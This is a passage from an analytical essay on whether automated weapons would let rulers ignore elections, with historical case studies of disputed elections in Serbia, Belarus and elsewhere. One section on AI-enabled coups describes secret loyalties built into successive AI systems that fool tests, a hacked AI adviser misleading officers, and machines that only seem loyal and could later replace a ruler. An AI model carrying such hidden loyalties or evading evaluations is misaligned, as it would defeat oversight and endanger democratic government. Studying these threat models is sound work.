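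He bases his ranking on other people's research and hasn't measured one cause against the other, and he warns that democracy is too recent to supply much data. In his conclusion he calls both paths the most plausible and worrying. They affect different parts of a defeated ruler's decision. Suppose work is automated and the winners plan to tax away his fortune, so living under them is worth 10 to him instead of 30. If his human army would win 95% of the time and the war would do 70 worth of damage, fighting is worth 25, so he now wants to stay. But if half his officers refuse and his chance of winning falls to 45%, fighting is worth −25 and he leaves. Automated work can give a ruler a stronger motive to ignore an election, and automated weapons take away the officers' power to stop him.

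Two papers from 2026 suggest that some of the damage could come before either kind of full automation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian control, including merged administrative and military systems and huge amounts of data gathered in one place, also appear in democracies. The systems needn't be very accurate or advanced. Such a database could help a ruler find the opposition's organisers years before he has robots that can arrest them, though he would still need police officers willing to make the arrests.

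*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is about war between states, but it also asks whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience. It argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and predicts that commanders will choose to replace human operators with AI because it is faster and may be cheaper. It suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their enemies keep humans in control. An agreement to do this would also preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders at home, if it covered the forces a ruler uses there.

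### Who would set the election aside

An election result could fail to take effect because the incumbent ignores it, a commander overrides it, or a developer controls the automated forces regardless of who wins.

**An incumbent who ignores a loss** is still head of state when the votes are counted. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. He then needs only to give an order that the robots treat as valid, with no hacking or secret plan. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it might even be legal in the United States to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief, though he thinks this would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, whose framers didn't plan for a robot army. He expects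 such a president to use no more violence than necessary. Drones would send protesters home, the president would dismiss or jail officials who refused to go along, and people would gradually realize that nothing was going to stop him.

**A commander who overrides the result** starts from a weaker position because he isn't the lawful head of the forces. Davidson takes his account of ordinary military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh thinks a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed, since most of them want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have won. Sometimes they gather the senior officers and declare that everyone in the room has agreed, expecting that nobody will object. These tactics create the kind of common knowledge that the thirty soldiers lacked, but in favor of the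 coup.

Machines that obey a commander will do so whether or not others are expected to obey him too. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the forces might be enough for a coup if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Forethought also describes a version with human soldiers, in which plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use so that it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support. Plotters have captured radio stations for the same purpose.

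A developer who controls the systems, such as the head of an AI company or of a government AI project, could have AI staff build a secret loyalty to himself into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass it on to their successors until it reached the army's weapons. Davidson thinks this is technically much harder than an incumbent's open demand for loyalty. The developer would have to destroy or hide training records and fool tests that nobody has invented yet. A real army would also have hundreds of different AI systems, some of them checked by contractors. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. He thinks this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons and several suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would remove the need for collusion.

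### Objections and replies

If no single person commands enough machines for a coup, a ruler who loses an election still has to worry about the other people who command them. Control could be divided by having different companies supply the systems and different officers command them. Forethought recommends this, so the disagreement is about whether the division would last. It gives several reasons for doubt. Training the best systems is extremely expensive, the first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Machines from different suppliers could also share flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them.

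If ownership of the machines stays divided, the balance that the turn-taking view relies on might return, but only if the owners are rivals who compete for votes. Four generals who each had a robot army could keep the peace among themselves without consulting anyone else.

Another reply is that designers can build machines that refuse illegal orders. Human Rights Watch assumed in 2012 that robots would have to follow any order, however inhumane, but this depends on how people design them. A machine has no career to protect and doesn't fear a court martial, so it might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. This is harder in a disputed election, where the two sides disagree about what the law requires. The loser might, for example, have a ruling from a friendly judge that annuls the vote. Forethought says it is unclear how an AI system should read the law when the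 parties contradict each other, and warns that a leader could use AI to write a convincing justification. Commanders also may not want weapons that question their orders.

Copies of one program would also tend to make the same judgement, whereas thirty soldiers might disagree about the judge's ruling and ten of them might refuse. If one machine accepted a justification, the others probably would too. This uniformity helps if the program is right, because nobody can bribe or frighten a few of the machines into joining a coup, but if the program is wrong, or somebody changes it, none of the machines would refuse.

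Loyal machines might also protect elected governments. Soldiers overthrew Mali's elected president in 2012, and he might have stayed in office if their weapons had not worked against him. Von Knebel lists fewer coups among the likely effects of military AI, but he treats this as making autocrats more secure. The machines protect whoever is in command. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups but less so against leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. Loyal machines would therefore protect a mature democracy from the rarer danger and make the more common one worse. A country with frequent coups might gain more, at least until its president loses an election, when the outcome would depend on whether the machines started obeying the winner.

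Finally, the machines may not obey anybody. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the police can't threaten a program or force a confession out of it. A ruler who knows his machines are unreliable has good reason not to give them the army, but he may not know. Davidson thinks a coup could still go ahead if the machines only seemed loyal, and that they might later replace the ruler. That risk should make a ruler more cautious, but it wouldn't give voters back any power over him.

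## Whether votes have tracked fighting strength

Writers who expect automated force to end elections assume that elections used to depend on people who could fight. The forecast view is the more specific claim that the vote count showed which side would win a fight. If that is right, rulers should have given more people the vote when their armies needed more men, and losing parties should have stayed calmer after a heavy defeat than after a narrow one. The evidence is better for the second prediction.

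### Votes in exchange for soldiers

According to von Knebel, European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. He thinks rulers needed large civilian armies and found them easier to raise if they offered political rights in return. One of his sources, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers army size in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Its main result is that railways made it possible to move and feed huge armies in the nineteenth century, and accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful late in the twentieth. This explains why rulers needed more men, but it doesn't show that the need led them to extend the vote.

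Some large countries don't fit the pattern. France gave all men the vote in 1848 after a revolution, with no major war under way. The German Empire had both conscription and votes for men over 25 from 1871, but voters couldn't dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the emperor. Engels hoped that conscription would give socialist voters military strength, but the emperor fell only when sailors and soldiers mutinied in November 1918, at the end of a lost war.

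In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni explain why a ruling elite might give soldiers the vote in return for fighting. Conscripts fight badly if they have nothing to gain from winning, so the elite promises them a share of the country's wealth, but it can break that promise once the war is over. Suppose a conscript will fight hard only if he expects to gain more than 4, and the promised share is worth 10 to him. If he thinks he has a 30% chance of getting it, his expected gain is 3 and he holds back. If a vote raises that chance to 80%, his expected gain is 8 and he fights hard.

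They support the theory with historical examples, and the timing of suffrage laws fits it. But timing is weak evidence, because major wars also bankrupt governments and set off revolutions. The theory also differs from the forecast view because it says soldiers get the vote for being useful against a foreign enemy. A ruler might make that bargain even if he could easily crush them at home.

Fear of revolt is closer to the forecast view. Von Knebel repeats a remark attributed to Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this idea on European countries between 1820 and 1938 in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014). They measured the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries, because a government's own decisions about the vote can cause or calm unrest at home. They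 found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after a revolution nearby, and some evidence that war also had an effect. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), using worldwide data, concludes that poorer men generally had to fight their way into the electorate, while women's suffrage depended more on competition between parties.

Revolutions abroad spread ideas as well as fear, so Aidt and Jensen can't be sure which influenced governments. Von Knebel gives fear less weight, but he concentrates on transitions that rulers led or helped along and sets revolutions aside, which probably makes fear look less important than it was. Even if fear was decisive, a government may give way to people it could defeat if defeating them would do too much damage.

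### Elections after the draft ended

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended the draft in 1973, France released its last conscripts in 2001 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. All four kept holding elections, and defeated leaders kept leaving office. Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and George H. W. Bush all lost and gave up command of a volunteer army. Donald Trump did the same in 2021 after trying to overturn his defeat. Sweden stopped conscription in 2010, voted out its government in 2014 and decided in 2017 to bring it back, with no visible effect on whether losers left office.

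The American armed forces now employ roughly one adult in two hundred, so most voters in a presidential election have no military role. This is good evidence against the idea that elections last only while most male voters are trained soldiers.

However, armies still needed soldiers after the draft ended. The thirty soldiers ordered to clear the square would be volunteers instead of conscripts, but any of them could still refuse. The end of conscription therefore can't show what would happen if no soldiers were needed. These countries also chose to end it when they felt fairly safe and had long experience of elections, so their record is weak evidence about a new democracy with a restless officer corps.

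Which citizens serve may also matter. When French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle in April 1961, professional regiments led the revolt and most of the conscripts refused to join. The revolt might have gone further with an all-professional force, but one failed putsch isn't enough evidence to establish that.

### Close votes and violence

The forecast view and the turn-taking view differ on narrow defeats. In the turn-taking view, a party that lost by 51 to 49 should be patient because it could easily win next time, while in the forecast view it is dangerous because it could also win a war. Take the earlier stakes (100 for government, 30 for peace under the other side) and suppose that fighting reduces the loser's payoff by 10. With a 49% chance of winning, fighting is worth 39 to the loser, which is more than the 30 it gets from peace, so it fights. After an 80 to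 20 defeat, fighting is worth only 10, so the loser accepts the result.

Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, argue that theorists who stressed the hope of winning next time had overlooked the second half of this comparison. They start with two former British colonies, Guyana and Mauritius. At independence, people of Indian descent made up about half of Guyana's population and about 70% of Mauritius's, and voters in both countries divided largely along that line. Guyana became a one-party state and Mauritius stayed democratic. The turn-taking view suggests the opposite, because either side could win in Guyana. They acknowledge that the two countries could differ for many other reasons.

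In one model, parties can either court voters with promises or coerce people into fighting for them. Elections help the underdog, which can promise more because it probably won't have to keep its promises. A party that would win 80% of the time if both sides promised the same wins only 60% of the time because its rival promises more. Fighting helps the favourite, because the winner punishes people who backed the loser, so people join the side they expect to win. A party with 60% support might then end up with 70% of the fighters. The vote therefore understates how strong the bigger side would be in a war, and in some versions of the model the bigger side starts one. If war is destructive enough, both parties prefer elections however support is divided.

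They tested one implication on La Violencia, the conflict between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives that began in the 1940s and killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people. For 755 municipalities, they compared the 1946 presidential vote with records of partisan killings from 1946 to 1950. Their index of competition is 1 where the two parties tied and 0 where one party took every vote. About a quarter of the municipalities had killings, and an increase of one standard deviation in the index went with a rise of more than 6 percentage points in the probability of killings. The estimate falls by about 40% when they control for factors such as geography, literacy and coffee growing, but regains most of that loss when they compare only municipalities in the same region.

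They call the evidence tentative because they had no source of variation in party balance that was clearly unrelated to violence. Party balance also doesn't fully explain their results. Evenly divided places were 23 percentage points more likely to have killings than places where Conservatives won at least 80% of the vote, but moderately Liberal places were also 20 points more likely, and places where Liberals won at least 80% were 14 points more likely. The Conservatives had just taken the presidency and were replacing Liberal officials, so some of this violence could have come from the government moving against Liberal strongholds.

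In Colombia, votes were a poor guide to who would rule. In 1946 the two Liberal candidates together won more votes than the Conservative, but he became president because they had split the Liberal vote. By 1950 the violence was so bad that the Liberals didn't run a candidate, and in 1953 a general seized power.

### Wars that elections may have prevented

*Elections and Civil War in Africa* (Cheibub and Hays 2015) applies the forecast argument to Africa, but holds that a vote can forecast a war only if domestic support matters in the fighting. During the Cold War, a superpower could keep an unpopular dictator in power, so a vote revealed little about his chances in a war. After 1990, foreign governments were less likely to decide an African war, and election results became more informative. The table shows how often civil wars began in a given year, by whether the country had held an election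 within roughly the previous two years.

| Period and type of election | No recent election of this type | Recent election of this type |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989, any multiparty election | 1.83% | 3.42% |
| 1946–1989, no party won over half the vote | 1.94% | 5.26% |
| 1990–2005, any multiparty election | 5.58% | 1.67% |
| 1990–2005, no party won over half the vote | 3.81% | 2.86% |

The last difference is small enough to be chance. So after the Cold War, elections were associated with fewer civil wars mainly when one side won clearly, as the forecast view predicts and the Colombian results suggest. But the samples are small. The percentages for 1990 to 2005 represent 29 new civil wars, 7 of them after a recent multiparty election.

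A simple comparison might understate the effect, because rulers may call elections when they already fear a war. *Elections and Civil War in Africa* tries to correct for this in its main estimates by modelling the decision to hold an election and the start of a war together. With the correction, a multiparty election lowers the yearly risk of civil war by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points without it. For close elections the reduction is 3.6 points. The result holds when Cheibub and Hays account for peacekeepers and for peace deals that required elections.

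The correction assumes that certain facts about a country, such as whether it is under military rule and how many multiparty elections it has held, affect the risk of war only by making elections more or less likely. This is hard to believe of military rule. The statistical checks find no sign that the assumptions are violated, but such checks can miss violations if several assumptions fail in the same way.

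Cheibub and Hays also think a rigged landslide deters rebels as effectively as an honest one. A government that can hold the opposition below 10% through bribery and intimidation could probably beat it in a war too. That is plausible, but it means the vote count can predict the winner of a war without showing how many people support each side, because it partly measures the government's ability to intimidate people. Neither they nor Chacón and colleagues compare the vote with who won once fighting started.

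### The damage a fight would do

In *Vote or Fight?*, Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021) study countries around the world since 1815. They count coups and coup attempts as fighting but leave out regional civil wars, because they want cases where someone tried to seize the government. They define voting as elections that an incumbent can lose and would respect. They don't require a broad franchise, so power could change hands by voting long before most people had a vote.

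In their model, a party that loses an election can still fight, but the damage this would cause usually deters it. They estimate that $100 spent on soldiers does around $2,000 of harm, and they argue that fighting does more harm to rich economies, which are easier to disrupt. After a 55 to 45 defeat, the loser in a rich country might expect 40 worth of damage from fighting, so fighting is worth only 5 to it, while peace is worth 30. In a poor country the damage might be 10, so fighting is worth 35, more than peace, and the loser attempts a coup.

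They measure how far each country's income per person is below that of the most productive country at the time. Countries close to that level have much less fighting, but world economic growth hasn't made fighting rarer overall. Using only the data on fighting, they can predict fairly well how often countries at each income level vote. Oil wealth and language divisions increase fighting and reduce voting, but by less than relative poverty does.

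This supports the idea that elections replace fighting, but gives the vote count almost no role in keeping losers peaceful. The prediction is also not very impressive, because a country can't settle power by both fighting and voting in the same period. The two rates therefore have to move in opposite directions unless many countries have a single dominant party. Democracy might also make countries richer. The paper answers that a well-known statistical test, which others have used to deny that income leads to democracy, fails to detect the effect in artificial data where income does lead to democracy. This shows that the test can mislead, but not that income causes democracy.

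### Voting for the side people fear

People could also see who is strong before an election and vote accordingly, rather than learn it from the votes. Ellman and Wantchekon (1999), in *Electoral Competition under the Threat of Political Unrest*, model an election in which one party could cause serious unrest if it lost. Suppose a voter would lose 2 under that party's policies and 0.5 under its rival's, but 10 in total if violence broke out. She votes for the threatening party once she thinks the chance of violence after its defeat is above about 16%.

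They apply this to El Salvador, where the right-wing party ARENA beat the former guerrillas of the FMLN in the 1994 presidential election. ARENA won even though it opposed land reform and about half the rural population had no land. In a poll that year, 65.6% of the electorate believed the military backed ARENA, and right-wing militias had killed six senior FMLN leaders since 1992. In the 1997 congressional election, when violence seemed less likely, ARENA led by only 33.3% to 32.1%. The change fits their explanation, but one election was presidential and the other congressional, and the FMLN may have needed a few years to learn how to campaign.

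Liberia in 1997 is a clearer case. After eight years of civil war, the warlord Charles Taylor campaigned as the man who could guarantee peace and threatened large-scale violence if the authorities postponed the vote. He won about 75% against the economist Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and others. That share was a poor measure of how many Liberians were on his side. It was also a poor forecast of how he would do in another war, which began in 1999 and ended with his loss of power in 2003.

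A threat can also help the other side. In Ellman and Wantchekon's model, if everybody knows exactly how much the dangerous party will tolerate, its rival can stay just inside that limit and offer voters both peace and more moderate policies. They think this happened in Chile, where Patricio Aylwin's centre-left coalition, which would probably have lost a war, beat a candidate close to the armed forces.

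In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone look for signs that voters fear a leader would refuse to leave after losing, using 932 competitive elections between 1945 and 2008. Outsiders can't always tell whether a leader who stayed in office won honestly or lost and cheated, so Bas and Stone estimate how likely each was. They then compare a model in which voters consider whether the leader would leave if beaten with one in which voters assume he would. The first model fits better in about 58% of the elections, which is too many to be chance, and the difference is larger for leaders with a military background.

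They conclude that leaders often win re-election because voters fear what would follow a defeat. This result depends heavily on their assumptions, since much of what they estimate can't be observed directly. They set the outcome in advance for elections in some long-established democracies and for a few notorious frauds. One of their estimates also fits poorly with the conclusion. They say a leader's military experience makes voters more intimidated, but in their figures voters are 21 points more likely to vote against such a leader.

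Their estimates of when beaten leaders leave give less support to theories based on force. The number of soldiers per person had no clear effect. A leader whose predecessor had stepped down after an election was 23.5 percentage points more likely to do so himself, as the turn-taking view predicts. But a large army can be disloyal, and a country's habit of peaceful handovers could have many causes.

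If fear does move votes, election results could predict who would win a war very accurately without showing how many people support each side. A ruler with enough machines to frighten voters might then win elections even when the votes are counted honestly.

### When the count was a good guide

Votes have tracked fighting strength best when the parties' own supporters would have done the fighting, with similar weapons and little foreign help. Rural Colombia in the late 1940s comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, though the Conservatives had the government on their side. In Africa after 1990, a lopsided result was a useful warning to the weaker side, whether it reflected popularity or intimidation. Votes have been a much poorer guide to strength where an army with its own loyalties would have decided the outcome, as in Chile.

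In the rich democracies, voters and fighters have been mostly different people for decades, yet incumbents who lost elections have almost always left office. The view that losers accept results because votes forecast who would win a fight therefore explains least about the countries likely to have automated forces first.

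## What made rulers leave after disputed elections

Incumbents who lose elections in rich democracies almost always leave office, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if they refused. Better evidence comes from elections where the ruler tried to keep power after losing or after rigging the vote. Some of these rulers fell within days of a mass protest, while others outlasted protests of about the same size.

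A crowd might force a ruler out by its own strength, for example by blocking the roads into the capital, stopping the power stations or breaking into parliament. Or it might succeed only because the soldiers and police who could disperse it refuse the order. If its own strength is enough, larger crowds should succeed whatever the police do. If refusal is necessary, crowds of the same size should succeed in countries where the soldiers and police refuse and fail where they obey.

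| Election | Evidence of the true result | Protest | Security forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines 1986 | Volunteers' count put Corazon Aquino ahead | Hundreds of thousands or more in Manila | Part of the army mutinied, and other units wouldn't attack | Ferdinand Marcos fled |
| Serbia 2000 | Parallel count from nearly half of polling stations | Up to 800,000 in Belgrade | Police commanders and the army ignored orders | Slobodan Milosevic conceded a day later |
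| Ukraine 2004 | Exit polls and leaks from inside the state | Nearly a million in Kyiv | Army and intelligence officers opposed a crackdown | Court ordered a rerun, which the opposition won |
| The Gambia 2016–17 | The official count itself | No mass protest | Army wouldn't fight a West African force | Yahya Jammeh went into exile |
| Belarus 2020 | Tallies from under a quarter of polling stations | About 200,000 in Minsk | Obeyed, apart from scattered resignations | Alexander Lukashenko stayed |
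| Venezuela 2024 | Tallies from over 80% of voting machines | Several days of protest in many cities | Obeyed | Nicolás Maduro stayed |
| Tanzania 2025 | None, since the main challengers couldn't run | Election-day protests in several cities | Obeyed and shot protesters | Samia Suluhu Hassan stayed |

The crowds in Kyiv in 2004 and Minsk in 2020 both came to roughly 2% of the national population (about 47 million in Ukraine and 9.4 million in Belarus), but the protesters won in Kyiv and lost in Minsk. In the Gambia hardly anyone protested, and the ruler left anyway. The outcomes match the conduct of the security forces much more closely than the size of the crowds. The security forces had declined to fight for the ruler or his chosen successor in the cases where he lost power, and had obeyed him where he kept it. Seven well-known cases can't establish a rule, though, and soldiers also desert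 rulers who are already losing power, so their desertion may not be the cause.

Brazil's disputed 2026 runoff is a different kind of case because the man who rejects the result doesn't hold office or command troops.

### How Serbia's opposition obtained its own count

Milosevic was president of Yugoslavia, which by 2000 consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. According to the Hoover Institution, he could rely in elections on friendly television, a little vote rigging, a divided opposition and a good deal of real support. In 2000 the opposition parties united behind one candidate, Vojislav Kostunica, but the International Crisis Group reported that year that very few people in Serbia believed Milosevic would willingly hand over power if he lost.

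Danko Cosic (2025), who was deputy director of a group called CeSID, describes in *Serbia* how it counted the votes. Four law students and a sociology professor had founded CeSID in 1997, after Milosevic's officials falsified local elections and three months of protest forced them to recognise opposition victories in several cities. The group recruited about 7,000 volunteers to watch the vote of 24 September 2000. Less than three weeks before the vote, the police raided its main office, took the equipment and questioned Cosic for days. CeSID had expected this and had prepared other offices, and the main one was partly a decoy.

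The authorities then barred CeSID's observers from the polling stations. But the law required every station to post its result outside, and Cosic says past fraud had happened after the station counts, at the 24 district commissions. Opposition party representatives were watching the counts, so CeSID trusted the posted figures, and its volunteers only had to copy them. They sent in results for between 4,800 and 4,900 of the country's 10,673 stations by telephone and email, and regional organisers collected the written forms as a check.

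CeSID's count gave Kostunica about 56% and Milosevic 35%. International IDEA writes that the government announced 49% for Kostunica, just short of a majority, which meant a second round. So even the official figures did not show Milosevic winning.

CeSID had covered fewer than half the polling stations. If Kostunica won 56% at those, and all stations were about the same size, he would have fallen below 50% nationally only if he averaged less than about 45% at the rest. That was possible, since volunteers are presumably easier to find in opposition towns. But AIM's *Serbia After Elections* (2000) reports that the opposition coalition and the Serb Radical Party also published results, and that these too showed the opposition far ahead. The Radicals had governed with Milosevic's Socialists and had no reason to exaggerate Kostunica's vote.

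CeSID also used a clause in the law that let interested parties inspect the results shortly after the vote. It sent teams to seven districts, five of them as a distraction. In the other two, it found a polling station where 100 of 130 listed voters had supposedly voted, and they were the first 100 names on the list.

Since television wouldn't air its figures, the group put them on billboards, flyers and posters. Unlike the leaked opinion poll in the earlier example, a billboard creates common knowledge. People had already filled the streets when the first results came out. AIM estimated that several hundred thousand people, perhaps more than a million, celebrated in city squares that week. Turnout was uneven, though. The CIA's *Opposition Protest Campaign Gets Started* (2000) estimated the crowd at one Belgrade rally, on the afternoon of 29 September, at only around 20,000. The opposition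 then gave Milosevic until three in the afternoon on 5 October to accept defeat, and called on everybody to come to the federal parliament that day.

### Contacts inside the police

Milosevic could send large forces against his opponents. The Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslav Opposition Works to Gain Support of Milosevic’s Police Forces* (2000) reported 100,000 police in a republic of 10 million people.

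Binnendijk and Marovic (2006) write in *Power and persuasion* that the student movement Otpor ("Resistance") studied earlier failures and then set two objectives: to bring a million people to Belgrade quickly, and to make sure that the security forces wouldn't follow an order to shoot. Marovic belonged to Otpor, so the article is partly a participant's account.

Arrests gave Otpor its best channel to the police. Between May and the election, the police detained more than 2,000 Otpor activists, about 300 of them five times or more. The government had told officers that Otpor was a terrorist organisation, but the people they interrogated were teenagers who wanted an election. The activists also learned what mood the officers were in. Fewer than 1% of the detainees were tortured, and Binnendijk and Marovic point out that this contact would have been harder if torture had been common.

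The first big test came on 4 October at the Kolubara coal mines, where a days-long strike by 7,000 miners threatened the country's electricity supply. Hundreds of police arrived to break the strike. The miners telephoned people in nearby towns, who came to defend them, and the police ignored orders to disperse the crowd. That night, according to the opposition leader Zoran Djindjic, police commanders told him that they would receive orders the next day but not carry them out. He added that the opposition hadn't fully believed them.

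Velimir Ilic, the mayor of Cacak, led a convoy to Belgrade on 5 October with bulldozers at the front and more than 230 heavy trucks. His account, in the Wilson Center's *The October 5th Mass March on Belgrade*, describes a much less peaceful day than Otpor's does. He says a whole anti-terrorist unit had changed sides, army officers had supplied weapons, and serving policemen had helped smuggle them into the capital. His people pushed through every police barricade, and the crowd broke into parliament. IWPR, a group that reports on conflict zones, describes a young man who showed a policeman the automatic rifle under his jacket and told him to decide for himself.

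Ilic's crowd had bulldozers and sticks, which would not have got past 100,000 policemen who were willing to shoot. The Independent's *Mayor planned storming of Parliament with police defector friends* reports that plainclothes policemen travelled with his column and urged officers to abandon the roadblocks. The broadcaster DW says that Milosevic ordered the police to fire into the crowd and the army to attack from the air, and that generals and police officers refused. Ilic also says that the army refused, and that two colonels from its commander's staff, who were with him, told the commander that Milosevic's reports of dead policemen were false. The opposition had never got a promise from the generals, and Djindjic later said that he still hadn't known the army's mood a few days before the storming of Parliament.

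The army had drafted Marovic two weeks before the election. On the evening of 5 October, all the officers in his unit disappeared, and the soldiers debated whether to join the protest with or without their weapons.

Milosevic also had elite units that lived apart from the public. The most feared, the Red Berets, had roughly 300 men, and Otpor wasn't sure how they would react. Hundreds of thousands of people were in the streets. The unit could have killed many of them, but it couldn't have cleared the city without shooting. It didn't try to, and its commander, Milorad Ulemek, had met Djindjic on the eve of the march and agreed not to act against the crowd.

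Ukraine's opposition did the same more systematically. A retired air force general, Volodymyr Antonets, spent almost two years building contacts among middle-ranking officers, so that their superiors would realise that those below them would not carry out an order to use arms. On the night of 28 November 2004, a week into the protests, interior ministry troops outside Kyiv received live ammunition. The army's chief of staff telephoned the ministry and threatened to put unarmed soldiers between those troops and the crowd, and the ministry's troops never arrived. Contacts alone had not been enough, as Volodymyr Filenko, who organised some of them, said that talks with the police "produced no result before the people went out in the streets".

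Whether an officer obeys an order to shoot can depend on whether he expects the ruler to survive. Suppose an officer who refuses loses 10 if the ruler survives, because the ruler dismisses him, and an officer who shoots loses 20 if the ruler falls, because he goes to prison. If p is the chance that the ruler survives, refusing is better when 10p is less than 20(1 − p), or when p is below two thirds. If p is 80%, he shoots. If an enormous crowd and a believable vote count bring p down to 50%, he refuses, and each refusal lowers p for the next officer. Ukrainian organisers tried to lower p and to raise the penalty officers expected for breaking the law. They told policemen that the government's candidate could not win and that those who broke the law would be held accountable. A journalist told Binnendijk that some intelligence officers helped both sides because they wanted to be on good terms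 with whoever won.

### How Lukashenko survived

Lukashenko had ruled Belarus since 1994. In August 2020 he faced Svetlana Tikhanovskaya, who entered the race after the authorities jailed her husband. Officials announced that he had beaten her 80% to 10%.

Her supporters also had a count, made by volunteers who ran an online platform called Golos ("Voice"). About half a million voters sent it photographs of their ballots, and the volunteers obtained official tallies from some 1,300 of about 5,800 polling stations. In those stations alone Tikhanovskaya had around 470,000 votes, roughly four fifths of the 590,000 that the authorities gave her nationwide. If the official total was correct, she averaged about 360 votes at these stations and about 26 at the others. The tallies proved that the announced result was false, but not that she had won, since Lukashenko was ahead in many of them.

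On election night the police attacked protesters with stun grenades and rubber bullets. In the first four days they detained nearly 7,000 people and beat many of them in custody, while the authorities cut off most of the internet. At first this made the protests bigger, and they came to look much like those in Belgrade. On 16 August perhaps 200,000 people marched in Minsk. Workers at large state factories went on strike, and a day later some of them shouted "Leave!" to Lukashenko's face. Policemen posted videos of themselves throwing their uniforms in the bin, and a few diplomats resigned.

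No important commander changed sides after the disputed presidential election in Belarus in August 2020. The riot police went on obeying orders, and the army stood behind them. The protesters kept their marches peaceful, taking off their shoes before they climbed on benches, and went home every Sunday. Managers sacked strikers and the police arrested their leaders. The authorities forced the opposition candidate, Tikhanovskaya, out of the country and jailed other organisers. When television staff walked out, Russians took over their work. Late in August Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a reserve of Russian police that could enter Belarus if necessary, and a loan of $1.5 billion followed. On 23 September President Lukashenko was sworn in without telling the public beforehand. By winter the big marches had stopped and the police had made more than 30,000 arrests.

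Putin's reserve may have mattered even though it never crossed the border, because it raised the chance, for the officer in the example, that the ruler would survive. The violence of the first nights probably helped Lukashenko too. An officer who has already beaten prisoners faces punishment if the ruler falls, even if he now refuses orders. If that punishment is worth 15, refusing saves him only 5 instead of 20 if the ruler falls, so he refuses only when the ruler's chance of survival is below one third. At 50%, he obeys, while an officer who took no part in the beatings refuses. Nobody has measured these risks among Belarusian policemen, but the explanation fits how few of them left.

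In Serbia, the police spent the summer of 2000 arresting students but mostly did not hurt them, so they could still change sides when they had to choose between the government and the protesters.

### Mutinies and foreign armies

In another account of these events, crowds matter little, and rulers fall when their own elite splits or a foreign power pushes them. The Philippines fits this account quite well. After the disputed election of February 1986, the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, mutinied with a few hundred soldiers. Some of their officers had been planning a coup. The crowds came afterwards, when the archbishop of Manila asked people on the radio to protect the rebels. Marcos's tanks stopped in front of the crowds, a helicopter squadron sent against the rebels joined them instead, and an ally of President Reagan advised Marcos to leave.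 The crowd might not have gathered there if the soldiers had not mutinied, but the few hundred mutineers would probably have lost without it.

In the Gambia, the ruler again fell because his army wouldn't fight for him, but this time a foreign army persuaded it rather than a crowd. Jammeh accepted his defeat in December 2016, then changed his mind a week later. West African states sent in a force much larger than his army, and his army chief said he wouldn't involve his men in a "stupid fight".

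In Venezuela the opposition had better evidence than anyone had in Serbia. The law entitles party witnesses to a printed tally from each voting machine. The opposition collected more than 80% of these tallies and posted them online, showing that Edmundo González had beaten Maduro by about 67% to 30%. But the armed forces stayed loyal to Maduro, the police arrested about 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but his circle kept the government and the election result was not enforced. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* relays a warning that his successors care more about regime survival than about democratic reform.

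Foreign pressure explains less in Serbia. The Russian foreign minister flew in to see both Kostunica and Milosevic, but The Independent's *Russian foreign minister arrives in Belgrade to meet Kostunica* reports that people in Belgrade had already seized the parliament and that an army spokesman said the army would not interfere. The visit may have hurried Milosevic's concession.

The strongest numbers for the elite account come from Dorsch and Maarek (2015), *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, which finds that 75% of irregular changes of leader in autocracies between 1875 and 2004, excluding foreign interventions, were coups in which one part of the elite replaced another. Mass revolutions were rare, but crowds still matter in their account. In their model, citizens can't tell whether hard times come from bad luck or a bad ruler, and an elite that expects a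 revolt removes the ruler first to keep the rest of the system. Using data from sub-Saharan Africa, they find that coups become more likely as unrest grows, and their attempt to test whether unrest causes coups suggests that it does. Protest can therefore bring down a ruler without bringing in the person who won the election. They cite a count in which 72% of authoritarian breakdowns between 1950 and 2006 led to no improvement in political institutions.

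The coup figure also depends on how people classify events. Soldiers arrested Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protest. That is a victory for the protesters in one dataset and could easily be a coup in another.

### Success rates, and which crowds get into the data

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth is the main source on how often mass campaigns succeed. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), activists treat one of Chenoweth's findings as a kind of golden rule: authoritarian governments have almost always given way once a campaign brought out 3.5% of the population at its peak. This is the closest the literature comes to claiming that the size of a campaign decides the outcome.

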